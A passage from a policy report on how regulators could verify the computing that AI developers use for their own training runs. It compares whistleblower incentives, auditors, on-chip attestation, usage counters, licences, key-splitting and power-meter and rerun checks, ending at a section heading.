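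The first figure is mildly encouraging, though it does not show how much of the honesty is due to fear of punishment. The one-in-three chance in the deterrence calculation comes from the second figure. It may be too high for an operator's own training runs because, unlike most financial fraud, they leave no records with a customer.

An earlier study by the same economists looked at 216 alleged frauds in large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. In health care, where American law gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. This suggests that payment matters a good deal, although the comparison is not an experiment.

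Dean and Larsen want companies to publish compute disclosures through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that California requires, and move the disclosures to financial filings or a stronger law as soon as possible. Financial filings would have two advantages over the framework. Executives who knowingly certify a false financial report can go to prison, so the punishment would fall on the people who make the decisions and not only on shareholders. And when the Securities and Exchange Commission collects more than $1 million because of a whistleblower's information, it pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the amount, which is at least $42 million on a penalty of $420 million. A large penalty can therefore also make discovery more likely, because it gives whistleblowers more reason to report. This would work only if the false figure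 also broke securities law, for example because it misled investors about something that mattered to them.

*How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, if penalties are harsh enough, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might suffice to verify how a company allocates its computing. The AI Futures Project still prefers auditors who have the same access as a privileged employee.

Auditors have incentives of their own. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

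AI auditing currently looks more like the normal arrangement in Gujarat, because under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that when the evaluation group METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it used computing credits that OpenAI paid for. The inquiry therefore depended on OpenAI's goodwill, though this does not mean METR's findings were biased. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could screen out incompetent auditors, but would not by itself change who pays them.

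Insiders could spot misreporting more easily if companies published their reports. Hundreds of people may see that 32,000 chips are busy, but most of them don't know what the company has told the regulator. If the report is confidential, as California's summaries of internal risk are, they can't tell that their own cluster is missing from it. A network engineer could compare published totals for each site with the machines that are there.

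## What on-chip mechanisms can check without the operator's word

Audits, penalties and rewards for whistleblowers are all meant to compensate for the operator writing its own logs. On-chip mechanisms could supply a record that the operator does not write, because a chip can sign a reading with a secret key that the operator never sees. The operator could suppress the reading, but could not change it without invalidating the signature. This holds only as long as the operator cannot obtain the keys and whoever issued them is trustworthy.

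### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it runs, and a distant party checks it. Nvidia's version is probably the best documented for AI chips. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026), it works roughly like this:

1. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The operator can unplug the chip or destroy it, but it can't read the key or put in another.
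2. Nvidia certifies the matching public key, through a chain of certificates that ends in Nvidia's own root certificate. The operator can withhold the chip's certificate. It can't make one for a chip that does not exist, because that takes Nvidia's signing key.
3. At start-up, code that nobody can alter after manufacture checks the firmware's signature and measures the firmware. The measurement is a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the firmware changes. The chip mixes it with the fused secret to derive a new key, the attestation key. The operator can choose an older firmware version that Nvidia once signed, unless the chip blocks old versions. It can't run altered firmware and still get the key that belongs to the approved one.
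4. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge. The operator runs the network, so it can block the message, but it can't reply with a recording from last month, which would contain the wrong number.
5. The chip returns a report with the random number and 64 records of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key. The operator can hold the report back. If it changes anything, the signature no longer matches.
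6. The verifier checks the certificates against its own copy of the root certificate, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. The operator has no say here, but Nvidia has a good deal.

The fused key and the unalterable start-up code are the chip's root of trust, which means that all other data the chip reports depends on them. If someone steals the key, the chip's signatures can no longer be trusted.

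A valid report shows that a particular genuine chip was running particular firmware a moment ago. The operator could pass the challenge to another genuine chip, but the certificate would identify that chip, so a verifier with a list of expected chips would detect the substitution. The GPU's report doesn't show what the chip is computing, because a chip running approved firmware can be used to train any kind of model.

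Remote attestation is already available in products such as Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a small program on its machines to collect the signed measurements, which an Nvidia service checks daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence also covers the H100's generation, Hopper, but its attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service also reports utilisation and power draw, but an operator could presumably alter those figures, because they pass through its machine and the signature Nvidia describes is for the integrity check.

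When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it stressed that installation was optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service for "neoclouds" outside the United States (younger cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips), so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits. The service covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, whereas Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues. The new requirement does not apply to American hyperscalers, and the service does not cover TPUs or Trainium.

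### Confidential computing as a precedent

Confidential computing is already designed to protect customers from a potentially hostile operator. A customer's program runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others), and the hardware encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to its GPUs. Data is encrypted as it travels between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same system. The GPU releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds.

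The technology has improved quickly. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, named the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation. Blackwell removes that limitation within a single system, but a frontier training run connects thousands of systems.

Confidential mode gives an H100 substantial but incomplete protection from a hostile operator. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers tried to read the GPU's control registers from the host machine, as such an operator might. About 8% of the fields returned a value in normal mode, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. They also found that some bookkeeping data stayed unencrypted, so a hostile operator might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands to the GPU.

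Confidential computing works for customers because they can withhold their data. A bank can check the attestation before it sends anything, and if the check fails, the operator loses the sale. When Google trains its own model on its own TPUs, it already has the data, the code and the chips. It could leave the protected mode off, and the public has nothing to withhold in response. The pressure to turn it on would have to come from a law.

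The bank wants its work hidden from everyone else, but the public needs to know at least the size and type of the operator's work. A hyperscaler that trained in a fully confidential mode could hide the run even from its own network staff, some of whom might otherwise report it. Encryption would also defeat taps on the network between chips, which Baker and colleagues think are useful only if the traffic is readable or the operator shares the keys. Turning on confidential computing everywhere could therefore make a hidden run harder to find.

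Two parties who distrust each other can use the technology together. A developer loads an encrypted model, a verifier loads encrypted test questions, and the hardware gives both of them only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. This approach is promising for models that a developer has declared and wants to have tested, but it does not help find models that developers have not declared.

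### Usage counters

A usage counter records how much work a chip has done. The H100 already counts its operations, memory traffic and traffic to other chips, but Ansari points out that Nvidia meant these counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. A counter for governance would also need to be impossible to reset, and the chip would need to sign each reading together with the verifier's random number.

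The verifier would subtract each chip's last reading from the new one and add up the differences. An operator that refused one reading would gain little, because the next reading would include the missing work. To hide the work permanently, it would have to refuse every later reading or break the counter.

Ansari compares three designs:

- Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest and, in Ansari's judgment, weakest against an operator that wants to cheat.
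- Thousands of tiny security blocks could sit throughout the chip. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. But they would be spread over the whole surface of the chip, with no single sealed boundary around them.
- A separate security processor in a sealed enclosure could watch everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, though nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

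No company sells any of these mechanisms for governance. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary mechanisms, which would then take about four more years to become common enough.

Even a perfect counter would catch only some kinds of misreporting. Suppose Google used 32,000 H100-equivalents for a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If it had reported the chips as idle, the counters would show 10<sup>26</sup> operations missing from the report, but the totals could match if it had reported them as busy ranking advertisements. A counter for traffic between chips might reveal the run, but the verifier would again be guessing at workloads from indirect signs.

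### Workload certificates

Workload certificates try to remove the guesswork. Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a record of each job, for example that a given model came from given code and data. The idea depends on secure boot, a start-up check that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software would then do the following:

1. It takes a declaration from the operator of whether the job is training or serving a model, and of where in memory the model's weights and the data will be.
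2. It tests the declaration against the code and the data that actually move through the chips. It can't assume that the cluster's final output is the model, because an operator could disguise a model's weights as something harmless. It has to look inside the job, for instance at how the chips combine their updates to the weights during training.
3. It checks any property that the rules require, such as the result of a safety test. Alternatively, it records the data so that the verifier can run the test later in a protected environment.
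4. It signs a certificate of what it found.

An operator with something to hide would delete the certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest several defences. A chip could keep a count of its certificates that can only go up. If the count is 120 and the verifier has received 118, two are missing. Each certificate could also state the chip-hours it covers. A chip has 2,160 hours in 90 days, so if its certificates cover 1,500, the operator has to account for the other 660. A second counter could go up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

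The operator might also mix compliant chips with altered ones that exchange data but record nothing. The compliant chips would then have to check the credentials of connected chips before working with them, and keep checking during the job.

If all this worked, it would be the best on-chip evidence about an operator's own training, because it would distinguish a training run from ad ranking. But it is far from ready. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on credible records of how a model was trained, and a limited version is open source (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). These tools suit a developer that wants to prove something about its model. Recognising weights and data that a developer is trying to disguise is still an open research problem.

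### Location checks

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at v kilometres a second, the chip is at most

r = ½ × t × v

kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the server.

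*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an operator can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. A sensible rule would require the operator to show that the chip is in a permitted place, and would treat a slow reply as a failure to do so.

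IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early policy institute paper on the idea, judged timed signals less precise than GPS but much harder to fake. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had more recently compared five types of location check with two colleagues. They also found timed signals practical. Only timed signals and physical inspections met their four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary network of a few dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

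Location checks are close to being widely used, and the Chip Security Act could require them for exported chips. They are well suited to catching smugglers, but a hyperscaler that trains a secret model in its own declared data centre would pass every check.

### Licences that expire

A chip could also stop working properly unless someone renews its licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a licence as a signed message with a budget and an expiry date, which the chip enforces without a network connection. The budget has to be in units that the hardware can measure, such as operations or running time, so a chip could not enforce a limit on "dangerous research".

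If each licence allows 10<sup>21</sup> operations, an H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would use one up in about 29 days, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need 100,000 licences. An operator that declines to request another licence loses the use of the chip. In one scheme that Ansari describes, performance falls to 1% when the licence runs out. The operator can't forge a licence without the licensor's signing key, or reuse an old one if the chip puts a new random number in each request.

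With attestation alone, an operator can ignore the challenge and go on training, but if the chip also needs a licence, it soon becomes nearly useless after dropping out of the scheme. The licence thus provides the leverage that a confidential-computing customer gets from withholding data.

Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor features for customers who pay, is a rough commercial precedent for on-chip licensing. But no leading AI chip needs a regulator's permission to run. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be enough to add licences to some existing chips. The chip's designer would generally have to help, since chips with secure boot accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

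Baker and colleagues also suggest a milder form for operators that fear an outside off-switch. A small, known group of the operator's own chips would grant the licences. The verifier would monitor all traffic to and from that group, so it could see every renewal but not refuse one.

### Limits on links between chips

The last mechanism would limit how fast chips can communicate, so that nobody can combine too many of them for one training run. The US Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved group of chips, with full speed allowed within it. No AI chip on the market has such a limit for governance, and Ansari calls the chip-level version speculative.

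The right bandwidth limit is hard to set. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, produces about 2,000 gigabytes of updates at every training step. One chip would need 33 minutes to send them at 1 gigabyte a second, but if the limit applied to each chip separately, 256 chips could divide the updates and send them in 8 seconds. Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Ansari mentions start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, but a limit fixed in hardware would have to remain effective for years.

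A link limit on in-house chips requires no report, so the operator has nothing to falsify. But a limit tight enough to stop training would probably also make it harder for the operator to serve large models to its customers.

### How the mechanisms fare in the three situations

The ratings below assume that the mechanism works as designed and that the operator has not obtained the keys.

| Mechanism | In products in 2026? | Operator trains the model itself | State compels the operator | Operator misreports |
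|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Yes | Little help: it identifies chips and firmware, not the job | Some: the state can order silence, but the operator can't forge a reply | Some: it exposes invented or swapped chips, not false labels |
| Usage counters | Only for debugging | Some: the total includes the operator's own work | Some: a secret run adds to the count, if the readings still reach the verifier | Good against understated totals, poor against false labels |
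| Workload certificates | Limited tools only | Good: they distinguish training from other work | Good for a foreign verifier, which would notice missing certificates | Good: false labels and gaps both become visible |
| Location checks | Yes, in early use | Almost none: the chip is where it should be | Little: they show only whether chips have moved | Some: they reveal chips at an undeclared site |
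| Expiring licences | Not for governance | Good if an outsider sets the budget, since the run stops when it is spent | Depends on the licensor: a state that controls it can approve its own secret run | Good: chips outside the scheme stop working |
| Link limits | No | Some: they cap the size of a run, whatever its purpose | Some: an order to the operator can't lift a limit fixed in hardware | Some: no report is involved, but small runs remain possible |

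The mechanisms that companies already sell do the least to check an operator's own training, because they serve paying customers and export officials, who don't need to know what a company like Google trains in its own data centres. Workload certificates and licences would do more, but nobody has built them to withstand a determined operator.

### The operator has the chips in its building

A cloud operator can take its computers apart, whereas a customer has to attack them remotely. In 2025, several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the confidential-computing protections of leading processors with fairly cheap equipment.

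Secure boot has a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which an attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the replaced firmware can pass the check. The general record is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this type. They also note that breaking into an up-to-date iPhone has become much harder than it was ten years ago, so good engineering helps.

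Some flaws lie in the circuits themselves, and no update can repair those. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The damage from a physical attack depends partly on whether the verifier has a list of genuine chips. Without one, an operator might be able to use a single stolen key to fake reports from any number of nonexistent chips. If the verifier has a list, the operator can use a stolen key to impersonate only the chip it came from, so hiding a run on 32,000 chips would mean tampering with about that many. A company could hardly do this without a large workforce, any of whom might reveal it. A flaw that software can exploit is more worrying, because the operator could use it on every chip at once.

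Petrie and Aarne distinguish two ways to protect the hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the chip before an intruder can reach the keys or the checking logic. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying past use. Promises about future use need a tamper-responsive one, because an operator that no longer cares about getting caught could open a tamper-evident enclosure and keep using the chip.

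Tamper evidence combined with random inspection could reveal tampering on this scale. The 32,000 chips in the example are 0.64% of a fleet of 5 million. If the operator had opened all of them, inspectors who examined about 470 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been opened. If all 32,000 were at a single campus with 510,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine fewer than 50. Ansari also recommends tamper evidence as the standard, rather than unbreakable hardware, by analogy with nuclear inspections. The seals would have to be hard to copy, and inspectors would need the legal right to enter the building and pick the chips themselves, which they lack in the United States.

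### Chips that do not reply

Attestation covers only the chips that reply, and some chips will normally not reply. If 1% of a fleet of 5 million were broken, in transit or in storage, 50,000 chips would not reply at any given time, more than enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A verifier would need a list of every chip the factory made and some way to confirm what happened to the missing ones, such as inspecting scrapped hardware.

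Older chips leave a larger gap. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new security hardware would take one to four years to reach all the leading designs, and that the previous generation would then stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip companies started now, the transition would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Google releases new TPUs quickly and might add the hardware sooner, but its old TPUs would keep running.

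### What a count of operations leaves out

Even complete and accurate readings would not show what a model can do, which is what the public cares about. The count could be 10<sup>26</sup> operations whether the result is a good translator or a model that helps people design pathogens. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a technical rule about operations may not prevent harmful capabilities, and that thresholds need regular review.

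A developer can also make a model more capable without a large new training run. Ansari lists four ways that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring skills from a larger one, enlarging a model after training, and using more computing power for each answer. An operator could do any of these on chips with accurate counters and valid licences while staying below a limit on training. Workload certificates that included safety test results could help, but only with dangers the tests can detect.

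## Who can vouch for a chip that the operator designed

A signed reading from a chip is independent evidence only if the operator does not control the signing keys. Nvidia controls the keys for the GPUs that Google runs, but Google designs its own TPUs, signs their firmware and can keep their keys. A verifier who checks a TPU's signature may therefore learn only that Google vouches for its own reading.

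### Two chains of trust at Google

Google's cloud contains both arrangements. Apple uses Google's machines for part of Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Google Cloud, those machines combine protections in Intel's processors and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with Titan, a security chip that Google installs across its fleet to check servers as they start up. Apple does not have to rely on Google to vouch for the GPU, because the certificates that verify the GPU's signature trace back to Nvidia.

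Google runs a similar service for its own users on TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the service should keep users' data hidden even from Google. The servers that receive requests use AMD processors with AMD's confidential computing, but the TPUs behind them rely on Titan chips, which Google gives their keys at the factory. An internal Google service compares a server's measurements with Google's internal reference values and, if they match, issues the server a secret key. A user's phone connects only to servers that can prove they have such a key.

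| What the verifier relies on | Nvidia GPU in Google's cloud | TPU in Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Key that certifies the chip as genuine | Nvidia's | Google's |
| Signature on the chip's firmware | Nvidia's | Google's |
| Reference values for the measurements | Nvidia's | Google's |
| Start-up check of the surrounding server | Google's | Google's |

The simplest way for Google to abuse its position would be to keep copies of the chips' keys. It could then make up any usage total in ordinary software and sign it with the right key. Nobody would have to open a chip, so inspectors would find no broken seals. Google could also write firmware that undercounts usage and add that firmware's measurement to the approved list. Nothing suggests that Google has done either.

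Google's description of its security hardware (Google, 2024) lists three kinds of attacker, none of which is Google itself: rogue insiders with physical access, rogue insiders with access to the software, and outsiders who break in. Those are sensible priorities for a company that protects customers' data. NCC Group's *Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025) summarises reviews that Google commissioned from the security company, first of the service's architecture and then of selected components. In the full report, NCC Group (2025) concludes that Google has robustly limited the risk to users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". That exception matters to a regulator that wants to know whether Google is hiding a training run, because the regulator's concern is what Google itself might decide to do.

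Google publishes digests of the service's software in a public ledger and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. The experts could then confirm that the servers run only software that Google has endorsed. This would make secret changes harder, but Google would still decide what to endorse.

Attestation signed with Google's own keys has some value to a regulator. A research team that tried to hide a run from Google's executives would probably have no access to the keys, so the readings would expose the run. A signed total is also harder to explain away in court than a spreadsheet entry. Attestation offers little protection when the executives themselves are hiding the run.

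Amazon is in much the same position. Its servers, including those with Trainium chips, use a family of security chips and network cards called Nitro, and the certificate chain for Nitro's attestation ends at Amazon. Microsoft rents out machines with AMD, Intel and Nvidia chips, whose designers can vouch for them independently of Microsoft. But Microsoft both designs and operates Maia 200, its in-house chip, so a verifier would again need someone other than Microsoft to control the keys.

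### Bringing in an outsider

Several methods can reduce a verifier's dependence on the operator's keys, but each requires the verifier to trust other people, whom a state might also be able to compel.

| Remedy | Who must be trusted instead | Could a state compel them? |
|---|---|---|
| Open design for the root of trust | Whoever installs the keys and checks that the chip really uses the design | Yes, if they are within its reach, though a public design is hard to alter secretly |
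| Comparing finished chips with the design | The laboratory and whoever picks the samples | Yes, unless laboratories in several countries repeat the work |
| Production counts | The foundry, the design partner and the memory suppliers | Partly, since they are in different countries |
| Signing keys split among several parties | Enough key holders to make a signature | Only if it can reach that many of them |

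Google uses two open designs for a root of trust. OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip, and Google draws on it for Titan. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started together, is a block that designers put inside a larger processor, such as a TPU, to measure the firmware and sign the result. Anyone can examine these designs for flaws, which is an advantage over a proprietary chip, but a public design does not show who has copies of a particular chip's keys.

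Two features of Caliptra could help with this. It can require two signatures on its firmware, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. Google would provide both for a TPU that it keeps, but a law could give one of the signatures to an outside body. Caliptra also lets an owner add fresh randomness to a chip after manufacture, which produces a new key that nobody can work out from the factory secret alone. If outsiders supervised that step, copies of the factory secrets would be of little use. They would have to supervise it for every chip, which would be more practical at the factory or the loading dock than at the data centre.

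Baker and colleagues also point out that a root of trust with an open design could be a decoy. A TPU might contain a perfect copy of Caliptra that signs whatever number the rest of the chip gives it. To rule this out, a verifier would have to trace the connections between the security block and the circuits that do the work, so Google would have to disclose more of the TPU than is already public.

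An outside company can also run the service that checks the evidence. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment* describes a Google Cloud product that can use Intel's independent verification service. This works well for Intel processors because Intel designed the chip and does not operate the machine. If Intel checked TPUs this way, it would still depend on Google's certificates to know that a TPU was genuine.

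### Looking inside the finished chip

To compare a chip with its published design, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and reconstructs the circuit from the images. A full comparison is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres wide. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many machines and scanning only the parts that matter, such as the security block. The laboratory could instead rerun the software that turned the design into a layout, but that software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single chip and may not give the same result twice.

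Researchers disagree about how much such a comparison would catch. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that close examination can reveal even some very subtle alterations. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more pessimistic in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper. Cankaya mentions an attack in which researchers changed only the chemical treatment of the silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout as it was, so the change was almost impossible to see.

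When an operator designs its own chip, a flaw in the design is a bigger worry than a change made during manufacturing. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that a foundry employee who tried to alter an existing design would need several approvals and leave a paper trail. But Google could put a weakness into its design before sending it to the foundry, and reviewers would have to find it in the design itself, where it could look like an ordinary mistake.

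### Counting chips at the factory

Production counts would address a different deception, in which the operator leaves chips off the list it gives the verifier. TSMC knows how many TPUs it has made, Broadcom or MediaTek knows how many it has delivered, and the memory companies know how many memory stacks they have supplied. Each TPU needs a fixed number of stacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips.

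These companies have no obvious reason to lie for Google, although it is a valuable customer. They also answer to different governments. The United States could order Broadcom to falsify or withhold its records, but would need help from Taiwan and South Korea to make the other companies' records match.

A count has to be very accurate to be useful. The 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the earlier examples would need only about 14,000 TPUv7 chips. If TSMC made a million of those chips and the records were off by 1%, the error would be 10,000 chips, most of what the run needs. Factories discard many faulty chips, so a small discrepancy would be easy to explain. Even a perfect count would show only how many chips exist.

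### Splitting the keys

Several parties can share control of a signing key so that no party can use it alone. If any t of the n holders can make a signature, then t holders must collude to sign something false, and n − t + 1 can block a signature by refusing.

| Holders | Needed to sign | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The internet's address system has used a scheme of this kind since 2010. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the system's master key at two secure sites. At each site, at least three of seven volunteers from around the world must be present before anyone can use the key. In 2017 Google described a similar internal scheme, in which an offline Titan certification authority issues identities only when a quorum of administrators, all of them Google employees, approves. Giving outsiders enough seats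 in the quorum to block a signature would be one of the cheapest remedies, because it needs no change to the chip.

The choice of t is a compromise. If the European Commission, Google and three other bodies all had to sign every firmware update, Google could not secretly change the firmware, but any one of them could delay an urgent security fix. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a worse case, in which a state that had found a flaw in everyone's chips could exploit it and refuse to approve the repair.

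Splitting a key also doesn't protect against copies made earlier. The new holders would have to create the certifying key together, under observation, and certify only chips whose own keys had never left the chip. This is feasible for future TPUs. For the millions already in use, outsiders would have to trust Google's account of how it created the original keys.

### Evidence from outside the chip

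These difficulties are the main reason Baker and colleagues do not rely on AI chips alone. If the same chip does the work and checks it, stronger security can mean a slower chip or a later release, and companies that compete on speed resist both. The hardware experts they interviewed said chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

Baker and colleagues explain that few researchers work on the problem because security engineers usually assume that at least one of the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud operator and the user is honest. Rival states cannot assume this when verifying each other's claims, because a government might coordinate all four. Even without government coordination, a hyperscaler that trains on its own chips is the designer, operator and user at once.

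An alternative is to put the check in a separate device that someone else makes. Petrie and Aarne propose one for their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). In the strongest version, the device's security processor controls an "Interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip. The Interlock can record or block whatever passes through it, and it encrypts what leaves. The verifier can then treat the AI chip as a black box, because even if Google had hidden something in the TPU, it could not send the TPU any work without going through the Interlock.

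The Interlock's position determines how much it can monitor and how fast it must be. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power it would take to encrypt an H100's data, relative to the chip's own.

| Interlock placed between the chip and | Data per second | Encryption cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory | About 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| Neighbouring chips | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| The wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

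The last position is the most practical because a third party could build the Interlock into a replacement network card. Amazon's Nitro is a precedent for using the network card as a security boundary, though Amazon makes that card itself. Hyperscalers have their own network hardware and software, which would be costly to replace.

A network card would miss most of the training traffic between TPUs, because they exchange it over direct links. A full group of TPUv7 chips, which Google calls a pod, has 9,216 chips, equivalent to about 21,000 H100s. A single pod could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four and a half months, and none of the traffic between its chips would have to pass through a network card. The Interlock would monitor the training data going in and the model coming out, but not the training itself.

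However, a pod consists of racks of 64 chips, and optical fibre connects the racks. One rack alone would need more than 50 years for such a run, so any large run has to send traffic through the fibres, where a verifier could read it without touching a TPU.

### Power meters and reruns

Power use is harder to hide than traffic. Suppose an operator's log lists 32,000 H100s as idle while they are training a model. A busy H100 draws up to 700 watts and an idle one perhaps 100, so the meters would show about 19 megawatts more than the log implies. On a campus with 510,000 such chips, that is roughly 5% of what the chips draw at full load, which a decent meter could detect. Like a usage counter, a meter is much less useful if the log mislabels the work the chips are doing. The verifier would then have to study finer patterns in the power draw.

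The power meter is less precise than a counter on the chip, but Google does not write the meter's firmware. Petrie and Aarne report that an early flexHEG prototype uses high-resolution power measurements. Baker and colleagues expect external sensors to be useful mainly where a verifier can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation, because nobody can convert power readings into an exact count of operations.

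A verifier can test what a declared job really was by rerunning parts of it. The operator hands over copies of the model saved at two points in training, with the code and data used in between. The verifier repeats that stretch of training on a cluster it trusts and checks whether the result matches the second copy. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might construct data that makes a false history pass, so the verifier needs further tests. They also pair rerunning with power meters, because rerunning cannot detect jobs that the operator did not declare.

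In-house chips used to be harder to verify because a verifier could not buy a TPU. Now that Google sells them, a verifier could run some in its own building, but it would still be using Google's hardware. Cankaya addresses this with a small trusted device that gives the untrusted chip the inputs but withholds the answer the operator claimed. A chip designed to cheat would then lack the information it needs to return the matching false answer. The trusted device only has to compare the two results, which a very small, well-examined chip can do.

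### MIRI's low-trust design

Cankaya applies the same idea to a whole data centre. The working paper is about treaties between rival states, and Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies may cheat together. The system must work with existing hardware and without any chip that both sides trust. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In MIRI's design, the two sides need to agree only about parts such as optical splitters, which are essentially pieces of fused glass that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

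The system would work like this:

1. Splitters copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. A simple device, called a network tap, reduces the copy to hashes and sends only these to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the data. It also recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the verifier's device is not leaking anything else.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data to an isolated room in the data centre. If it cannot, it has failed the check.
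4. Three small clusters in the room rerun the sampled work. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. With 300 random checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records. With 3,000 checks, it has the same chance of catching one that falsifies 0.1%. These probabilities do not depend on the size of the fleet, which helps with a company as large as Google. They hold only if checking a false record always exposes it and all the relevant traffic passes through a tap.

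That second assumption requires a lot of physical security. Guards or cameras would have to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch. Inspectors would have to look for hidden radio links and signals in the power lines. The monitored group could be as small as a few hundred chips for serving a model, but for training it might have to be the entire cluster, because otherwise the taps would have to read the very fast links between chips in the cluster. The engineering company Amodo Design is still studying whether optical splitters work at those speeds.

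Nobody has built the whole system. Results for some of its parts are encouraging:

- Cankaya reproduced the exact arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese language model, in software. Two runs of the same job often differ slightly because of rounding, and an operator could use that as an excuse for a mismatch.
- Researchers at Rice University built a network switch that removes hidden signals from traffic at high speed. It was reprogrammable, however, and a treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which does not exist yet.
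- Other researchers had an AI model inspect readings such as power and memory use. In a demonstration, it classified jobs as training or serving and estimated the size of the model.

Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the model or the data. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself takes about 0.4 seconds on that chip, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. That could be acceptable for spot checks, since 1,000 proofs would take one A100 about nine days. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not reproduce the rounding of a real AI chip, and frontier models are far larger than the one tested.

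### People as a check

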